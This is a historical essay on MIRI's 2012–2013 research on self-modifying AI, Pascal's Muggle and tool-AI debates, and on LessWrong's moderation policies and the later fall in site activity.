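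I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether tools are easy to build. But Karnofsky's main claim was that they are safer, and Yudkowsky did not deny that there might be a difference. He wrote that he had not made much progress in specifying what people gain when a human must approve an AI's plan, which is the question the tool proposal depends on.

At the time, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were debating AI that programmers would design step by step. Many people now use AI systems as agents that browse the web, write software and do other tasks for them. This supports Yudkowsky's point that people often prefer software that acts to software that advises. The same systems can also just answer questions, as Karnofsky expected, and the popularity of agents doesn't count against his claim that tools are safer.

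### MIRI's turn to mathematics

SIAI held its first workshop on logic and probability in November 2012, and in 2013, under its new name, MIRI, it made mathematical research its main work. This partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time, though Yudkowsky had already spent a year on such research with Marcello Herreshoff. He presented the results on LessWrong.

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" is about whether an AI that improves itself would keep improving faster and faster. Yudkowsky thought this depended on the returns from reinvesting intelligence. If each improvement makes possible another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first, but if each makes possible one 10% larger, the total has no limit. He proposed comparing different assumptions about these returns with evidence from human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs.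 He had debated the question with Hanson in 2008, and MIRI included the paper in their book of that debate. Hanson's starting point was that companies already use one another's tools to make better tools, so self-improvement alone doesn't settle how fast growth will be.

The other research posts concern an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee every situation the successor will meet, so it must prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the AI must prove that its own proofs are always correct.

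Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic proves "if this system can prove X, then X is true", then it also proves X. A system that could prove its own reliability for every statement could do so for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 equals 1. A system can prove the reliability of a weaker one, so the AI could build a successor with slightly weaker mathematics. But each successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations there would be little mathematics left.

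In June 2013 Yudkowsky posted "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", a draft paper with Herreshoff on AIs that approve successors much like themselves, as one tile repeats another. The two found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. One reader pointed out that people trust their own reasoning without a formal proof that it is sound, though nobody understands how they do this well enough to program it. This suggests that the obstacle may be specific to one way of building AI. Yudkowsky later added a note to his first epistemology post, reminding modern readers that people then still sometimes designed AIs instead of training them.

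In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, from March 2013, he described a different approach by Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley. A system cannot contain a complete definition of its own truth, but perhaps it can contain a nearly complete description of its own probabilities. Consider the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you give it 29%, it is true, and if you give it 30%, it is false, so no exact answer is stable. Christiano's system gives it almost exactly 30%. The system can determine that its own figure is between 29.99% and 30.001%, but not whether it is above or below 30%. Christiano and his colleagues proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but did not show how to compute one.

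Christiano had brought the idea to the November workshop, where he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz spent a week proving that one version after another would not work. They found a version that might work a day after the workshop was supposed to end. MIRI (2013) announced it in March, and the mathematician John Baez wrote about it. One LessWrong reader admitted never having expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy.

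Another reader found that the main theorem, as stated in the draft, was trivial. The statement was missing a prime symbol, and the proof established the stronger claim. A more serious objection was that Christiano's conditions allow an agent to choose the worse of two options. Suppose option B pays $5, while option A pays $10 unless a certain sentence is true, and the agent gives that sentence a probability of 10%. A is then worth $9 on average. But an agent that is practically certain to choose B can believe almost anything about what would happen if it chose A. If it believes that the sentence would then probably be true, it values A at less than $5 and chooses B. Yudkowsky said in the post that the work had not yet solved the problem of self-modification. A later critic found the result interesting but thought that MIRI had oversold it.

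### Pascal's Muggle

Some SIAI supporters had told Karnofsky that the organization's goal was important enough to deserve money even if its chance of success was tiny. He considered this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a problem Yudkowsky had named in 2007. In it, a stranger claims to control our world from outside, as a computer simulation, and offers to save an enormous number of lives for $5. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle*, posted on 8 May 2013.

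Probabilities assigned before seeing evidence usually penalise complicated hypotheses. Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the stranger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), a 332-bit description is enough to cancel that out. But he can just as easily offer to save a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. That number takes only a few words to describe, so the penalty hardly grows while the stakes become vastly larger, and an agent who multiplies probability by lives saved will pay him.

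Hanson had suggested a second penalty. Very few people can ever decide the fate of N others, so the probability of being one of them should be roughly 1 in N. Multiplying that probability by N lives gives an expected stake of about one life, however large N is.

The difficulty appears when the stranger offers evidence by tearing open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself. If the person first gave the stranger's claim a probability of one in a googolplex, nothing he could see in a lifetime would be enough to convince him, because a hallucination would always be more likely. He is a Muggle, Rowling's word for people without magic, because he cannot believe in magic even when he sees it. He would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could someday create a googolplex people.

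Yudkowsky saw a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when the stranger is honest, the probability rises to a billion in N, and the expected benefit becomes a billion lives. The person pays and so responds to the evidence, but is still almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky found this solution suspiciously clever. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong and start listening. He tentatively proposed using both penalties and reconsidering them when strong evidence arrives.

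Hanson agreed with the general idea but expected people to find new counterexamples. One commenter objected that bystanders have no influence over the outcome, so the penalty doesn't stop them from believing the stranger, but anyone who steps forward to pay must stop believing him. This is a good objection, because everyone on the street sees the same evidence in the sky. Yudkowsky called the problem semi-open when he posted the essay, and later changed this to "wide-open".

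He did not think that the case for AI safety depends on tiny probabilities. He imagined a future that could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and whose fate depends on the 10¹¹ people who have ever lived. Allowing for about ten decisions of similar importance, he put the prior probability of being in such a position at 10¹²/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around a room on Earth is enough. Being one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute substantially to saving the future lowers the prior by only another factor of ten million, which takes another 23 bits to overcome.

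Yudkowsky therefore thought that people living now should expect to find opportunities with a reasonable chance of doing enormous good, and that high stakes do not mean the chance of success is low. Karnofsky had already acknowledged that Yudkowsky rejected the argument from a tiny chance. They still disagreed about SIAI, because the calculation shows only that a person could have this much influence. A donor would also need evidence that SIAI's work was likely to help.

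## Moderation rules and the site's falling activity

Yudkowsky had firm views on moderation well before he deleted Roko's post. In April 2009, two months after founding LessWrong, he argued in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves.

Yudkowsky imagined a forum as a garden of intelligent discussion that a fool wanders into. The fool does more damage if he is just articulate enough for others to feel obliged to correct him, because he then dominates the conversation. The older members stay because they have invested so much in the place, but fewer good newcomers join. Then a second fool arrives and the two start talking to each other. At that point, the old members with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave.

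Yudkowsky blamed this on self-doubt. He wrote that people with an academic background see censorship as a grave sin, but that a university can allow free speech because it charges thousands of dollars for entry and grades its students. He also thought people have an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone become chief, so they treat a moderator who deletes things as if he were seizing power. He argued that moderators who wait until they feel certain act too late.

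LessWrong spread the job of moderation among its readers by letting them vote, and Yudkowsky urged them to use their downvotes. He bet that when readers wanted to downvote a comment but worried that they merely disagreed with it, the comment really was bad at least nine times out of ten. He thought that a community whose moderators really were abusive was probably not worth saving, and that anyone who disliked the person in charge could leave.

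His evidence was his own experience of forums he didn't name. It is plausible that the members with the best alternatives leave when discussion gets worse, but if so, they will probably also leave when they find the moderators arbitrary, which is a reason against heavy moderation.

### The karma charge and the hidden threads

In June 2012 one of LessWrong's moderators asked Yudkowsky for guidelines, because trolling and ill-informed ranting had increased. The moderator read or skimmed everything on the site but felt too timid to ban anyone except spammers, a weakness Yudkowsky had described in 2009. He replied that solving the problem would require a change to the software.

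By the end of August the software deducted 5 karma from anyone who replied to a comment with a score of −3 or lower. It warned people first, and it deducted nothing if the comment fell to −3 after they replied. Yudkowsky wanted arguments under bad comments to die out. He noted that on one day around that time, all the site's top comments were replies to heavily downvoted ones, so a low score was not stopping a bad comment from starting a long and popular argument.

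Many readers disliked the 5-point penalty for replying to comments at −3 or below. Several hadn't noticed much trolling and asked for examples. One had already lost points twice for answering people who were not trolls but had said something unpopular. A newcomer with three downvotes would struggle to learn why, since anyone who explained would lose points. A reader who wanted to reply could avoid the penalty by first voting the comment up to −2. A troll with two extra accounts could push any new comment from 0 to −3, so that anyone who answered it would lose points. Another reader noted that people would now lose points for replying to disagree with one of Yudkowsky's own comments, which was then at −19.

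Most of these faults come from treating a low score as a sign of trolling. One reader doubted that even a quarter of comments at −3 came from trolls, though they thought perhaps 60% were noise. Another suggested applying the penalty only to replies to people whose karma over the past 30 days was negative, which would have exempted replies to a regular user who wrote one unpopular comment. Yudkowsky apparently ignored the suggestion. A few readers defended the change, or at least asked everyone to try it for two weeks before complaining.

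The penalty for replying directly to downvoted comments did not stop the long arguments. A user called eridu started several, and people could often continue them further down the thread without being penalized. One reader who had asked for examples of the problem accepted these arguments as a good one. Another had taken part, learned something, and preferred it to a dull day at work.

Yudkowsky had considered deducting karma for every reply beneath a downvoted comment. Instead, the site began to hide such threads from its lists of recent and top comments, as cousin_it had proposed a year earlier. This gave people less reason to reply, because nobody needed to correct an error that few would see.

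The change also gave a single vote a lot of power. One reader wanted to see less of a discussion whose latest comment, by the user Wei Dai, was at the top of the recent comments list. The reader downvoted a comment eight levels further up, which was at −3 and had 38 others beneath it. Wei Dai's comment vanished from the list, and the reader then described the trick so that others could judge it. Another user predicted that the change would roughly halve the number of comments under heavily downvoted ones, but nobody seems to have checked.

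### The rules of December 2012

On 23 December 2012 Yudkowsky proposed a rule that would let moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against "sufficiently identifiable real people or groups", along with replies that repeated the details. The rule wouldn't cover aliens or the imaginary people in philosophers' thought experiments. A recent post had prompted the proposal, although the post's author had withdrawn it after other users objected.

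Yudkowsky reasoned that talking about such violence makes it more likely and makes LessWrong look bad, and that many other forums ban similar talk without harm. In the comments he complained that people kept inventing claims that SIAI's ideas encouraged attacks on AI researchers. Nobody at SIAI had suggested this, and he wanted a rule he could point to. A reader replied that leaving a vile comment up with a careful refutation underneath reassures outsiders more than deleting it.

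A second, broader rule let moderators remove talk of breaking laws that are "actually enforced against middle-class people", such as laws against kidnapping but not marijuana. Yudkowsky argued that discussing a crime on the public internet either promotes a bad idea or, if the crime is somehow a good idea, ruins it.

One reader asked what the rule would have banned 50, 100 or 250 years ago. Another replied that an abolitionist would have been foolish to shout plans in the town square for freeing slaves. But a third pointed out that it would not have been foolish to argue that freeing them was right, even by force. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies much better to plans than to moral arguments, and the rule as written did not distinguish between them. One comment made a more useful distinction, allowing the objection that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total results, seems to permit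 robbing banks for charity, but not the remark that a certain bank in Missouri looks easy to rob.

Yudkowsky said he wanted to hear about consequences he had missed, and possibly to bet on them, but was not taking a poll. One reader predicted that "bright iconoclasts" would leave and that angry rows about moderation would become more common, but admitted that a bet on the first would be hard to settle. The same reader noticed that people complained less about the rules than about not being consulted. Yudkowsky could have told the author that the post was stupid and suggested deleting it, without announcing a policy.

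Some readers supported the rule, and one commented mainly out of concern that the other replies might not be representative. But Yudkowsky's manner lost him goodwill. A student who had planned to give SIAI about $100 had second thoughts, less because of the rule than because Yudkowsky didn't seem to take the objections seriously. A reader who approved of the rule thought his dismissive replies might harm the site's image more than half a dozen bad posts would.

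Three days later he posted a deletion policy in an attempt to set down the informal rules he had been following. It allowed but did not require moderators to delete spam, harassment and personal information, which most forums ban, as well as information hazards. They could also delete discussions that had drifted away from rationality if people continued after being asked to stop.

Readers were calmer this time, and some called the policy ordinary. One noticed that the section on information hazards excluded harm to mental health, so it didn't seem to cover the ban on Roko's topic, which was still in force. Others checked Yudkowsky's claim that flashing lights in an episode of *Pokémon* sent 685 children to hospital, most of whom had seen the lights only on news reports. A reader cited an account in which 618 children had gone to hospital by 7:30 that evening, 39 minutes after the scene and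 before the news programmes replayed it.

The owner of another discussion group said it had run for a decade with almost no moderation and no trouble. But someone with moderating experience firmly agreed with *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*.

On 5 February 2013 Yudkowsky announced an official "uncensored" thread on Reddit, where LessWrong users could say what they could not say on the forum. Outsiders were probably less likely to mistake a thread on Reddit for LessWrong's own opinion. The announcement was popular, with 97 points, but drew only 18 comments.

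### When activity fell

In 2012 some users were more worried about growth than decline. In *Call For Agreement*, posted that September, a web professional warned of an "eternal September", in which newcomers arrive faster than they can learn a forum's habits. The name comes from the college freshmen who used to disrupt online discussion groups every autumn. LessWrong had gained over 13,000 members since November 2009 and received over three million visits in the preceding year. Between 600 and 1,000 people posted each month.

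But the same figures suggest that growth had already slowed. About 300 people were joining each month, compared with an average of about 380 a month over the 34 months in which 13,000 had joined. At least one unusual spike had raised that average, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

In 2014 a user charted the Discussion section and found that the number of posts had been falling since 2011, though the trend over the last year was less clear. The total karma readers gave each month also fell, while the average per post held fairly steady. The user inferred that fewer people were visiting. However, someone with access to the traffic records said visits had peaked in 2012 and had since fallen by perhaps 15%, less steeply than posts. The site's yearly survey gained more than 400 respondents between 2012 and 2013. People seem to have kept reading while writing fewer posts.

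The 2014 charts leave out posts with zero or negative karma, so they would show a fall even if readers had only become stricter. They also leave out comments, and some of the missing posts had probably become comments. One user observed that pieces once good enough for Main now went into Discussion, and those once good enough for Discussion went into open threads, where people posted short items as comments.

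In November 2018 another user published graphs of posts per month and comments per post over the site's whole history. One reader saw a stable number of posts but a slow fall in the comments on each. The average number of comments depends heavily on a few writers, and one of the site's developers pointed to Scott Alexander, whose posts drew enormous numbers of them. The developers' own graphs looked different, partly because the developers had filtered out spam and grouped the data differently.

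In *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), a member of the development team called 2015 to 2017 the Great Decline. The analysis counted how many logged-in users posted, commented, voted or viewed something each month. According to a comment from the team, most measures peaked around 2011 and then held steady or declined slowly until 2015.

The dates therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a similar number of people stay active but each writes fewer posts, a count of posts will fall years before a count of people does. The 2019 figures also omit posts with two or fewer upvotes and visitors who were not logged in, who accounted for more than ten times as many views as logged-in users. And because the figures are three-month averages, a brief protest like that of December 2012 would barely show.

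### Why people wrote less

Users who discussed the 2014 charts often complained that the best writers had gone. Scott Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, apparently in part to write about politics, which LessWrong avoided. The blog began too late to explain a fall that started in 2011, but it may have helped prevent a recovery.

Activity may have fallen because the site had done its job. The user who made the charts listed, as one option, letting it fade into an archive of its best articles. Another user thought that a forum about succeeding in life would naturally lose the people who succeeded, because they would have less time to debate online. A third remembered the best old posts and hesitated to add anything worse. These causes would produce a gradual fall with no clear starting date, which fits the charts but is hard to test.

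The move to offline work fits the timing better. One user asked what had happened in the autumn of 2011, and the first rationality camp run by SIAI's circle had taken place that summer. People who met at the later CFAR workshops kept in touch through private mailing lists and Facebook, shared houses and started businesses, so they needed the forum less. Another user thought that posting on LessWrong had come to lower the status of people at MIRI somewhat, because it marked them as followers. But the camp can have reached only a small share of the site's hundreds of active users, so it would have mattered in 2011 only if it drew away the most productive ones.

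*Call For Agreement* expressed the fear that newcomers would dilute the culture. In 2014, one user did feel that members no longer shared an outlook and that posts had become less insightful. But many newcomers should produce more posts, so their arrival does not easily explain the falling activity. The steady average karma is also weak evidence against this explanation. It is weak because users had noticed that scores were inflating as more people voted.

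Several people blamed the decline in activity on how posts were received. One had written a piece for Main that scored well, but he felt as if he had done something wrong because almost all the comments were neutral or negative. Karma also gave people little reason to make an effort. In 2012 a user estimated that silly comments about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel earned about 20 points each, and important technical corrections about 1. Complaints about this culture went back to 2011, which fits the timing of the decline. But one long-time reader remembered much harsher comments on the original Sequences, when Yudkowsky was writing the most.

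Another user blamed the decline on Yudkowsky's treatment of Roko in 2010, which may have led capable outsiders to write on their own blogs instead. Activity kept rising into 2011, so any such effect was slow. The rules of 2012 and 2013 came too late to have started the decline. As for the iconoclasts, one group of users did start a blog together because they thought LessWrong was getting worse for the subjects that interested them, but nobody counted such departures. The most direct evidence comes from a former contributor who had mostly abandoned the site. He gave Yudkowsky's "high-handed interventions" against his posts as one reason and a personal attack by another user as a big reason.

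Yudkowsky's departure cannot have started the decline either, since he posted more in 2012 and 2013 than in the two years before. His reasons for leaving are less certain. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* says the site wasn't fun for him any more, but RationalWiki is a hostile source. A LessWrong user recalled him saying that he preferred Facebook because he could block tiresome people there, whereas on LessWrong dedicated arguers drew him into endless point-scoring.

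Yudkowsky gave a similar account in about 2025. He wrote that even Twitter felt better than LessWrong, because LessWrong's commenters put "more effort into more complicated misinterpretations" and got more visible upvotes for them. This explains why he stayed away and may also explain why he left, but he was writing some 12 years later.

By then Yudkowsky had the powers he wanted, since the site's developers had let authors delete comments on their own posts after its relaunch in 2017. He had hoped that this would draw him back, but it didn't. He had not used the power against the comments that annoyed him, because he didn't expect readers to sympathise, although in 2009 he had told moderators not to wait for that kind of approval.

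The steep fall of 2015 to 2017 came after he had gone, so his absence may have contributed to it. His novel, which had brought in many new users, ended in March 2015, and that may have contributed too. Just before the relaunch, hardly any new users were commenting. According to *LessWrong*, Scott Alexander compared the users of 2015 to a "pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a place that its founders had abandoned.

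To attract people to the relaunched site, the developers asked Yudkowsky to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there, and new users began to comment again. The book appeared about five weeks after the new software, so the figures cannot separate its effect from the software's. By 2019, *Data Analysis of LW* put the number of people posting each month at about 75% of its historical level, but commenting had not come close to recovering.
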